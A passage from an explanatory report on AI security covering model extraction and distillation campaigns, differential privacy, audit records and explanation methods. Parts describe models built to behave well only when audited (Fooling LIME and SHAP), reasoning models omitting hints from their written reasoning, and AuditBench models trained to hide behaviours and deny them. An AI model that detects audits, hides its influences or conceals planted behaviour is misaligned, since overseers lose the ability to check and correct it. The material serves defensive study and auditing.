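| Model extraction | Permission to send queries, usually many | A model that imitates the original, at least on some tasks |
| Model inversion | Queries that return scores, or the weights | An approximation of training data, such as a typical picture of one person |
| Membership inference | A particular record and the model's score for it | A probable yes or no on whether the record was in the training data |
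| Extraction of memorised text | Queries, ideally with the beginning of a passage | Passages of the training text, word for word |

Theft of the weights is the most serious of these threats, because the thief can then attempt attacks on the training data in private, with unlimited queries. The thief can also remove the model's restrictions by training it further.

### Stopping the weights from leaving

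Model weights are files, so ordinary security measures provide most of their protection. The owner keeps few copies, encrypts them, gives few people access and requires two people to approve a transfer. The attacker in the October LiteLLM case satisfied a two-person rule with two stolen tokens, so requiring a physical device for each approval as well is safer.

Limiting outgoing traffic makes a large model slow to steal. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a thief could copy in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes 18.5 days, which gives staff time to notice. Roughly 3,000 people could still use the model at once, since a user who receives 100 tokens a second needs only about 3 kilobits per second. However, a thief who first compresses the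 weights to half a byte each would need less than five days under the same limit.

Encryption doesn't fully protect a model's weights, because a computer has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Some newer chips keep the weights encrypted in memory and decrypt them only inside the processor, which makes it harder for someone who controls the rest of the machine to copy them.

The owner loses most of these options when the model runs on equipment in the field. If the AIVD's licence-plate reader runs inside roadside cameras, someone who steals a camera may be able to extract the model from it.

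### What a query limit achieves

An attacker without the weights has to send queries, which the AIVD proposes to restrict by rate limiting. If the attacker wants N answers, each account may send r queries a day and the attacker has k accounts, the number of days needed is

T = N / (r × k)

For a training set of a million answers, this gives:

| Accounts | Limit of 100 queries a day | Limit of 10 queries a day |
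|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 years | 274 years |
| 100 | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 1,000 | 10 days | 100 days |
| 25,000 | Less than a day | 4 days |

An attacker needs 334 accounts to finish in 30 days under the higher limit. If the provider cuts the limit to a tenth, the attacker needs ten times as many accounts, but honest customers with a lot of work get less done.

*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaign ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June 2026, so the average account had about 26 exchanges a day, and a daily limit of 100 per account would not have affected it.

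A limit is more useful if accounts are hard to get. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes attackers exploited most often to set up false accounts.

The owner can also make each answer less informative. A spam filter that returns a 32-bit score reveals up to 32 bits per query, while one that returns only "spam" or "not spam" reveals at most one. Five 32-bit weights contain 160 bits, so recovering them exactly would take at least 160 verdicts instead of five scores. That slows the attacker down, but 160 queries are still easy to make, and an approximate copy needs fewer. Returning only verdicts also prevents customers from seeing how certain the filter is.

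Providers cannot reduce a language model's answers to one bit, because the answers are the product. But many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers often show only a summary of it. The full reasoning is especially useful to someone training a rival model, because it contains the method as well as the result.

### Distillation

People who extract a language model's abilities usually do so by distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. For each question x and teacher's answer y, the training program adjusts the student's weights to lower the loss

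L = −log p(y | x)

where p is the probability the student gives to that answer. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for a lot of computing power, but it can transfer selected skills. A few thousand answers may be enough. In one of the papers AsiaOne mentions, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. A single account limited to 100 queries a day could collect 5,000 answers in 50 days.

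In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same month, reports model extraction attempts by companies and researchers around the world.

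### The September 2026 advisory

In a joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation published on 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from, and systems that switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

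The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is different from directing them.

Part of the agencies' case against DeepSeek cannot be right as written. They say that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or they may have got the period wrong. The error does not refute the wider accusation, which fits what Anthropic had reported separately, but it is a reason for caution about details that outsiders cannot check.

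The agencies recommend three actions to US AI companies:

1. Detect suspicious accounts and behaviour, for example new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, or usage that is out of proportion to the subscription.
2. Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that they gain less from them.
3. Share intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, since one campaign may use all of them.

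SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies do not say who would organise this sharing between competitors or what legal protection the companies would have.

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry is right about the technique, and the US agencies also call distillation legitimate and useful in research. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI restricts the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic does not allow customers to train competing systems without permission.

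The stronger complaint is therefore that the companies allegedly got access through false accounts and resellers, and the ministry said little about that in its reported reply. At talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters in the story AsiaOne carried.

It is also unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

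### Answers that spoil the copy

Altering answers is the most controversial of the three recommendations. SecureWorld says a provider might reduce the depth of the reasoning, give a different but correct line of reasoning, or vary the style. The provider would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the change, but not suspected distillers, because they could look for a way around it. The Next Web objects that any customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

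There could be many such customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other accounts. The detector would flag 22,500 distillers and nearly 50,000 honest customers.

Altering or restricting a model's output may do little to weaken a copy trained on it. *DistillGuard* (2026) evaluates nine such defences, most of which gave limited protection against even the simplest attacker. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a defence can look effective straight after distillation but fail once the attacker trains the copy further. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) show that one well-known defence counts as effective or not depending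 on the assumed attacker. They want every evaluation to state how many queries the attacker can make, how much data the attacker has and how the attacker uses the interface.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a method meant to make a model harder to copy without affecting honest customers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an attacker who asks the same question from 50 accounts normally gets 50 different answers to train on. The method links the random choices across accounts so that the extra answers add less new information. Each account still gets every possible answer with the same probability as before. The link works only between questions with similar meanings, so the method would presumably hinder an attacker less if each account asked different questions.

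### Is extraction still almost undetectable?

The AIVD's 2023 statement that owners can hardly detect model extraction or inversion is out of date for large distillation campaigns. Google's systems recognised one campaign, of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's hidden reasoning, while it was happening. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes distillation among the misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the broadcaster WDEZ reports that the cases involved seven China-based labs.

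Providers find these campaigns by examining many accounts together. A single request for careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest someone is building a training set. Anthropic also noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. In the campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, an account with 26 exchanges a day would look ordinary, but the accounts together had about 640,000 a day.

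The reports cannot show how many campaigns went unnoticed, and both companies have an interest in presenting their defences as effective. Detection also does not undo the copying. Anthropic sent its letter about Alibaba five days after the campaign's last recorded day, by which time the operators had 28.8 million exchanges. When a provider bans an account, the reseller opens another. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests to make the distillation harder to spot. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that leading companies' efforts against misuse in general have had "mixed success".

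Small extraction campaigns are much harder to detect. Someone who spreads 5,000 questions over 50 accounts for a month sends only three or four a day from each. A simple model is even easier to copy unnoticed. For example, five queries are enough to copy a spam filter that scores emails on five words and returns the score. Google advises every organisation that offers its own model as a service to watch for extraction, including those with specialised models such as financial analysis tools. Few of them will be able to see activity across millions of accounts, as Anthropic and Google can.

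None of these reports describes detecting model inversion. An attacker who has the weights can attempt it without sending the owner any queries, so there may be nothing to detect. The AIVD's warning still seems right for model inversion and small-scale extraction.

### What a model reveals about its data

In model inversion, the attacker searches for an input that the model strongly associates with a particular answer. To reconstruct the face of "employee 12" from a face recognition model, a program can start with a grey picture and repeatedly change the pixels to raise the model's score for that employee. Evasion uses the same kind of search but limits the size of the change. The result of inversion is usually a typical picture of the person rather than a particular photograph.

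Membership inference works because models tend to do better on examples they were trained on. A model might give the right answer a probability of 98% for a patient record in its training data and 80% for a similar record that was not. The loss, defined earlier as −log p, would be 0.02 for the first record and 0.22 for the second. An attacker could guess "member" whenever the loss is below 0.05. A more careful attacker trains several models with and without the record to learn what loss to expect in each case. If all the training records come from a cancer clinic, a correct guess of "member" reveals that the person was a patient there.

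Language models can also memorise text. An attacker can test for this by supplying the beginning of a document and checking whether the model continues it word for word. This works best for passages that appear many times in the training data, so removing duplicates helps protect privacy. Encryption and access control protect the stored dataset but not what the model has already learned from it.

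### Limiting what one record can reveal

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the finished model. Let M be the training program, which uses random numbers, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that D contains one extra record. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible models,

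Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails, and developers usually set it far below one divided by the number of records.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Any attack comes down to a rule that answers "member" for some models and "not a member" for the others. Let S be the set of models for which the answer is "member". If the record was in the data, the probability of that answer is the true positive rate, TPR = Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate, FPR = Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Substituting these into the definition gives

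TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 1, a false positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, the attacker can identify at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, of the true members. If the attacker tests 10,000 people, half of whom are in the data, they will correctly identify at most about 136 members and wrongly label about 50 non-members as members.

The same reasoning applied to the answer "not a member" gives another limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR − δ), which is the stricter one when ε is large. The lower of the two limits gives these values for a false positive rate of 1%:

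| ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the differential privacy guarantee rules out almost nothing, although known attacks may succeed much less often than the guarantee allows. Calling a model "differentially private" is therefore of little use without giving the value of ε. When ε is small, the guarantee is unusually strong for this field because it covers attacks not yet invented and attackers who have the model's weights.

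### The price of privacy

Developers usually achieve differential privacy with the clipping and noise described earlier under gradient shaping. The noise makes each weight update less accurate, and clipping each example's gradient separately takes more memory and computation than ordinary training.

Noise is a particular problem for large models because the program adds it to every weight. If C is the clipping limit, B the number of examples in a batch, d the number of weights and σ the strength of the noise, the averaged gradient has a length of at most C, while the noise has a length of about

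σ × C × √d / B

With σ = 1 and batches of 1,000 examples, the noise is as long as the longest possible gradient for a model with a million weights. For a billion weights, the noise is about 32 times as long, and the developer needs batches of nearly 32,000 examples to make the two equal again. For a trillion weights, the developer needs batches of a million. Private training therefore needs very large batches, although this comparison overstates the damage because much of the noise changes the model in ways that hardly affect its answers.

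Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, gives an idea of how much differential privacy limits a model's performance. Google trained this language model from scratch with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2). It has 1 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models, and by Google's own comparison it performs about as well as unprotected models from roughly five years earlier. Google found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with the beginnings of passages from its training data.

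The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than one person. If someone's private details appear in ten sequences, the general rule for groups of records raises ε from 2 to 20, which makes the guarantee practically worthless. The guarantee also does not hide a fact that appears in many sequences.

A less demanding option is to use differential privacy only when fine-tuning a pre-trained model on private records. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its customers' emails could protect those emails this way. It would have to count all of a customer's emails as one record, and the guarantee would not cover the text that the original developer used for training.

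## What makes a model auditable, and does an audit reveal an attack?

An auditor can draw on records of how developers built an AI system, logs of what it did in use, and explanations of why it gave a particular answer. Official guidance often groups these under auditability or transparency, but a system may have one without the others. For example, a developer may keep perfect records of how a model was built even though nobody can explain the model's answers.

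The AIVD, as described earlier, is mainly interested in explanations, and it advises developers to plan for them before they train a model. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) and ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) put more weight on records and logs. ETSI is a European standards body, and its provisions on this subject are nearly identical to the British ones. In both documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation:

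| Evidence | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Records of how people built the system | An audit trail for models, datasets and prompts; how developers obtained public training data; hashes of model components supplied to others | The web address and collection time of training data; a log of changes to the operator's standing instructions |
| Logs of what it did | Logs of system and user actions | Analysing those logs; monitoring the model's internal states |
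| Explanations of its answers | Nothing specific | Outputs that people can easily assess, for example because they are explainable |

A developer can therefore meet all of these requirements with a model that nobody can explain, and an operator can meet them by keeping logs, even if nobody reads them.

### Reconstructing a suspected poisoning

The NCSC advises developers to record who changed a dataset or model and when, which data each model learned from, and a hash of each trained model. They should also be able to return to an earlier version. For the spam filter described earlier, a useful set of records might contain:

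| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Data record | Source, collection time, hash and labeller of each email, and any later changes |
| Build record | Data, code, settings and random seed behind each version, its hash, its test results and who approved it |
| Configuration log | Every change to thresholds and rules, with its author and time |
| Use log | Time, email, verdict and model version |
| Access log | Who read or changed any of the above |

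Suppose that on 2 November a customer complains about fake invoices from a company called Norvik. Staff could investigate as follows:

1. They search the use log for "Norvik". The filter stopped all 35 such emails before 12 October and has let 212 through since. Version 14 went into use on 12 October.
2. They run the 212 emails through version 13, which stops 207 of them. The model has changed, so new wording in the emails is not the main cause.
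3. The build record shows that both versions used the same code and settings, but version 14 also learned from 40,000 new emails. The configuration log shows no changes.
4. In the data record, 310 of the new emails mention Norvik, all with the label "not spam". One contractor's account supplied and labelled 296 of them.
5. They train version 14 again without that account's emails. The new version stops 205 of the 212 invoices, which is strong evidence that those emails caused the problem.
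6. They put version 13 back into use and look for other models that learned from the same account's emails.

The staff still don't know whether the contractor cheated, made a mistake or lost a password. The access log may help, for instance if it shows that someone used the account from an unfamiliar place.

The investigation started with a complaint, because nothing in the records had looked suspicious. This fits the UK government's view that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If the attacker had used a rare trigger instead of a company name, there might have been no complaint.

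Staff also needed old logs. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to investigate a compromise that they did not notice immediately. If this company had deleted its use log after 14 days, the oldest entry on 2 November would have been from 19 October, a week after the change. But keeping logs longer also adds risk, because a log of customers' emails is valuable to attackers.

For web data, the collection time matters as much as the address. If an attacker bought an expired domain on 1 March, the time shows whether the developer downloaded its pages before or after the sale. Without the collection time, an auditor has to treat every page from that domain as suspect.

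### How to explain one answer

A model is easiest to explain when people can read it. The NCSC recommends trying simple, interpretable models first and using a neural network only if the task requires it. In the simple spam filter, an email with "prize", "transfer" and "meeting" scores 3, and the explanation is just the words' weights of +3, +2 and −2.

Dividing a score among the parts of an input in this way is called feature attribution. It is harder for a neural network because the effect of one word can depend on the others. Suppose a more complex filter gives these scores:

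| Words in the email | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "prize" | 2 |
| "transfer" | 1 |
| "prize" and "transfer" | 5 |

Adding "prize" raises the score by 2 if "transfer" is absent and by 4 if it is present, an average of 3. Adding "transfer" raises the score by 1 if "prize" is absent and by 3 if it is present, an average of 2. These averages, called Shapley values, add up to the full score of 5. A widely used method called SHAP estimates Shapley values for models with many inputs.

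Another method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input and asks the model to score them. It then looks for a simple linear model g that gives similar scores, by minimising

Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model under audit, the weights of g are the explanation, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalises explanations that use many features.

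Both methods query the model with artificial inputs. For example, if a customer received an email with both words, nobody sent the other three emails in the table.

### The horse pictures

The AIVD's example of a classifier that recognises horses by a watermark matches a real case. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) compared two image classifiers, a neural network and one that used an older technique, Fisher vectors. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 pictures, and both recognised horses well.

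The team explained the two classifiers' answers with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards through a model from its output, dividing the output among the pixels so that the shares add up to the whole. A heatmap then shows which pixels mattered most. For the neural network, these were on the horse and its rider. For the other classifier, they were often in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

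To check this, the team edited the pictures. Cutting off the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's answer but hardly affected the neural network's. When they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the dataset's makers collected the pictures automatically from Flickr, and neither they nor the competition's participants noticed the tags for years. Ordinary accuracy tests could not expose the problem because the test pictures had the same tags. The tag is an example of the natural trojans described earlier.

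Looking through thousands of heatmaps takes a long time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar ones. For horses, the groups showed four strategies: looking for a horse and rider, for hurdles and other riding equipment, for the tag in upright pictures, and for the tag in wide pictures. The program also revealed a flaw in the neural network that the team had missed when inspecting heatmaps by hand. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that the developers' software had added at the edges to make the pictures square.

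This approach worked because the tag and the padding were in the pictures the team examined. A heatmap cannot highlight a backdoor's trigger that is missing from the auditor's pictures.

### Explanations made to order

A dishonest developer can also design a model to produce misleading explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants to sell a discriminatory model to customers who will check it with these methods. The team exploited the fact that both methods rely on artificial inputs, which often look quite different from real ones. Their model e combines a biased classifier f with a harmless one, ψ:

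e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

This has the same structure as a backdoored model, except that bad behaviour is the default and the audit triggers good behaviour. The team trained an ordinary classifier on real and artificial inputs to tell them apart.

They tested the attack on records of 6,172 criminal defendants (COMPAS), 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased classifiers used only race or, for the loans, only gender. The harmless ones used a single feature, which for the first two datasets was an invented one unrelated to race. The table shows how often the harmless feature replaced race or gender as the most important one in the explanation:

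| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Decisions that stayed the same in the version designed to fool SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | 80% |

In one LIME explanation, the weight of race went from −0.42 to 0, and the weight of the invented feature went from 0 to 0.42. The version designed to fool LIME still made exactly the same decisions about real people as the openly biased classifier. To fool SHAP, the attacker had to accept changes to between 9% and 25% of the decisions.

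An auditor can make the attack harder by using several explanation methods, since models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Researchers have also worked on more resistant methods, including *SHLIME* (2025). But the auditor could have found the bias in the COMPAS model without any of these methods, by comparing its decisions about real people of different races. The model predicted that every African-American defendant would reoffend and that nobody else would.

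Real data is much less useful for finding a backdoor, which makes a model behave badly only when triggered. An auditor therefore needs unusual inputs as well as the real ones used to catch a model that behaves well only during audits.

### When a model reports its own reasoning

In the March 2026 guidance, New Zealand's NCSC and its partners recommend using, where possible, language models that write out their reasoning. They add that better explainability makes problems such as poisoning easier to identify. But a model's written reasoning sometimes omits what influenced its answer.

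Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models with published weights on 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a suggestion from the user or information apparently meant for the grader. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In an earlier test that Young cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time.

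The results also depend on how the reasoning is judged. When Young applied three judging methods to the same 10,276 answers, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found more favourably that several leading models wrote reasoning that people could follow and that contained the steps needed to reach the answer. The two findings are compatible, because a model can write a complete argument for answer B without mentioning the hint that led it to choose B. Emmons and colleagues note that their method measures models' default behaviour and does not replace tests of models that deliberately evade monitoring.

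Even incomplete reasoning can help an auditor who reads enough of it. If a model mentions a hidden influence in 39.7% of the affected answers, and these are independent, the chance of at least one mention in ten answers is

1 − 0.603¹⁰ ≈ 99%

At a rate of 2%, the chance is only 18%. That rate is realistic for some models, since Young cites experiments in which models rewarded during training for exploiting a hint mentioned it less than 2% of the time. An attacker who plants a backdoor can presumably also train the model not to mention the trigger. A suspicious remark in the reasoning is worth investigating, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model is sound.

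The auditor also needs the full reasoning. Young's keyword count found acknowledgments of hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Many providers show only a summary of the reasoning.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers test how well audits work by planting flaws in models and asking auditors to find them. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, did this with models that predict how patients will fare after a stroke. They trained eight clean models on data from a large clinical trial and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some treated a known risk factor as protective, and some predicted a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

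The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, which could run calculations and query the models but not see their weights. It audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were of the same flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, it listed the planted flaw first.

The rest of the list was much less reliable. Of 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these were real but small irregularities, while 15% of all checked reports described something they could not find in the model. The auditor also reported more problems for clean models (17.3 on average) than for flawed ones (10.0). A long list of problems therefore does not indicate tampering, and someone has to check each item.

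These flaws were also easier to find than a backdoor. They were large, the auditor's instructions named the three types of problem to look for, and each underestimated group contained 6% to 13% of the patients. A script written specifically for these types found all 24.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task: the models hid their flaws, and the auditor did not know what kind to expect. They gave each of 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety, and then trained the models not to admit to it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per audit, and one correct guess counted as success.

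| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue plain text, with a second AI model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write users' messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's internal numbers to make it more honest | 22.3% |

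The three best tools don't need access to the model's internals. Tools that read or change the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. One reason is that these tools give the agent a lot of irrelevant material to pursue. For example, the honesty tool often made models falsely confess to misbehaviour.

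Interpretability tools did help in some cases. One of them, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal numbers down into recognisable topics. When a model was secretly biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 audits without this tool and in eight with it, because topics related to regulation suggested what to ask about. But two of the tools that do not look inside the model let the agent find the bias in 15 of 16.

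How the attacker trains the model strongly affects whether an audit succeeds. The average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group is most like a real attack. They expect more capable agents to use the tools better, so the best auditors of late 2026 may already exceed these rates.

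*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted medical biases. The auditor found biases about race most often, followed by gender and then age. It did much better when a model's answers tended to state the bias openly (a correlation of 0.79), so a careful attacker would avoid building such a model.

Human auditors have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, and another in which teams that could only query the models failed to identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

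### Who may see what

Explanations also help attackers. If the five-word spam filter explains each score, an attacker can copy the filter by sending one email that contains all five words, instead of five separate emails. A spammer can also use the explanation to choose which words to add.

The NCSC suggests giving people different levels of detail according to their role, instead of choosing between secrecy and openness for everyone. People who need some transparency but are not fully trusted could get a summary or a graph, less precise numbers, or fewer queries. For the spam filter, the owner could divide access like this:

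| Role | Access |
|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The verdict |
| Customer's security staff | The main reasons in words, for a limited number of emails a day |
| Maintenance engineer | Scores and error logs |
| Independent auditor | Weights, training records and full logs, on the owner's computers |

An auditor with this much access is a valuable target, so the owner should log what the auditor does and prevent copies from leaving the building. The auditor must also check that the audited model is the one customers use. The company imagined by Slack and colleagues had to build a classifier to recognise an audit, but a company that hosts its own model could send the auditor's queries to a different model. To guard against this, the auditor could compare the hash of the audited model with that of the model in use, and send some queries through ordinary customer accounts without telling the company.

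Outsiders still have to trust the auditor's judgement. As with red teaming, this is easier if the auditor publishes what access the team had, which methods it used and how long it worked. This information would not help an attacker much, and the auditor can withhold details of a weakness until the company has fixed it.

Secrecy is also a poor defence against an attacker who has planted a backdoor and so already knows the trigger. Refusing an auditor access to the training records and weights would mainly protect the attacker from discovery.

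## How do the frameworks of different countries compare?

Many national frameworks for AI security resemble each other because they draw on the same documents. In the clearest case, the European Standard of December 2025 derives from the British principles of 2022, which the AIVD also cites in its brochure.

### From British principles to a European Standard

| Date | Document | Documented link |
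|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | NCSC's principles for machine learning | First in the line |
| November 2023 | Joint guidelines of 18 countries | Refer readers to the NCSC's principles for detail |
| January 2025 | UK code of practice | Builds on the joint guidelines |
| April 2025 | ETSI specification TS 104 223 | Follows the UK government's plan to turn its code into an ETSI standard |
| December 2025 | European Standard EN 304 223 | Reinforces the principles of the specification |

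The NCSC wrote *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023) with the US agency CISA and other international partners. The guidelines recommend security practices for four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The NCSC later revised its own principles to follow the same stages and added a fifth for the end of a system's life.

The UK government turned this advice into 13 principles made up of requirements and recommendations. It consulted the public from May to August 2024, and 80% of respondents endorsed the plan. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%, although the respondents may not be typical of the companies that would have to follow the code.

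ETSI completed its specification in April 2025 and adopted the European Standard on 8 December. The standard has the same 13 principles as the British code, in the same order. The trade association techUK traces the standard to the code and the 2023 guidelines in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

In 2023, the NCSC and its partners advised developers to share hashes or signatures of model files and datasets as soon as they had trained a model. The UK government later made hashes a requirement, but only for model components that a developer supplies to others, and that provision does not mention datasets or signatures. A developer can therefore comply by publishing a hash without the protection of a signature.

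The 2023 guidelines and the ETSI standard do not appear to build on the Dutch brochure. It is missing from the guidelines' reading list and from the standard's 25 references, which include publications by the NCSC, NIST and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The Dutch principles and the European Standard probably resemble each other mainly because both draw on British work.

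The UK and Singaporean frameworks are also connected. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* refers to Singapore's guidelines, and the NCSC recommends AI Verify, a Singaporean testing tool. Agencies that recommend the same measure may therefore be repeating one judgement rather than confirming it independently.

### The five Dutch principles in the later documents

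The table shows where the documents in this line cover each of the AIVD's principles. The last column describes the British code, which has the same principles as the European Standard.

| AIVD principle | NCSC's revised principles | Joint guidelines (2023) | UK code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset quality | Own section, with quality measures and version control | No own section; one factor in choosing a model | No own principle; records of where public data came from |
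| Data validation | Covered under supply chain and retraining | No own section; checks on data and user feedback | No own principle; checks required, and repeated when the model changes |
| Supply-chain security | Own section | Own section | Own principle |
| Robustness | Spread over several sections: red teaming, cleaning and checking inputs | No own section; adversarial training as an option, testing before release | A requirement to withstand attacks, and a principle on testing |
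| Auditability | Sections on records, logs and the choice of model | Records and logs; explanations as one factor in choosing a model | Records and logs required, explainable outputs recommended |

Supply-chain security is the only one of the five with its own section in all three. Dataset quality has lost the most prominence, and only the NCSC's principles treat it at length. They list measures such as completeness, consistency and balance between classes, and give rules of thumb for size. One rule is 1,000 images per class, so a classifier for 43 traffic signs would need 43,000 images. Following this rule may make the classifier more accurate, but it does little to protect against an attacker, because a dataset of that size can still contain a few hundred poisoned images.

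The wording on robustness became much stronger after the 2023 guidelines, which advise developers to consider the value of adversarial training when they choose a model. The UK government's later code requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks. Judging by the test results described earlier, nobody could meet that requirement if it were taken literally. The code also accepts that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems after all controls are applied, so the requirement only makes sense as a duty to design and test with attacks in mind.

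The documents also differ in scope. The 2023 guidelines cover every type of machine learning, but the NCSC's principles do not specifically cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The NCSC considers its development too different and says it probably needs further measures. This exclusion matters more now than when most systems were classifiers, because developers use reinforcement learning to train many language models and agents.

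### Attacks, stages or risks?

Agencies also organise the subject differently. The AIVD lists principles and attacks separately. The NCSC describes the BSI's *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell* (2023) as an introduction for developers to the most relevant attacks and possible defences. The BSI also has a catalogue of criteria for assessing AI cloud services throughout their life cycle.

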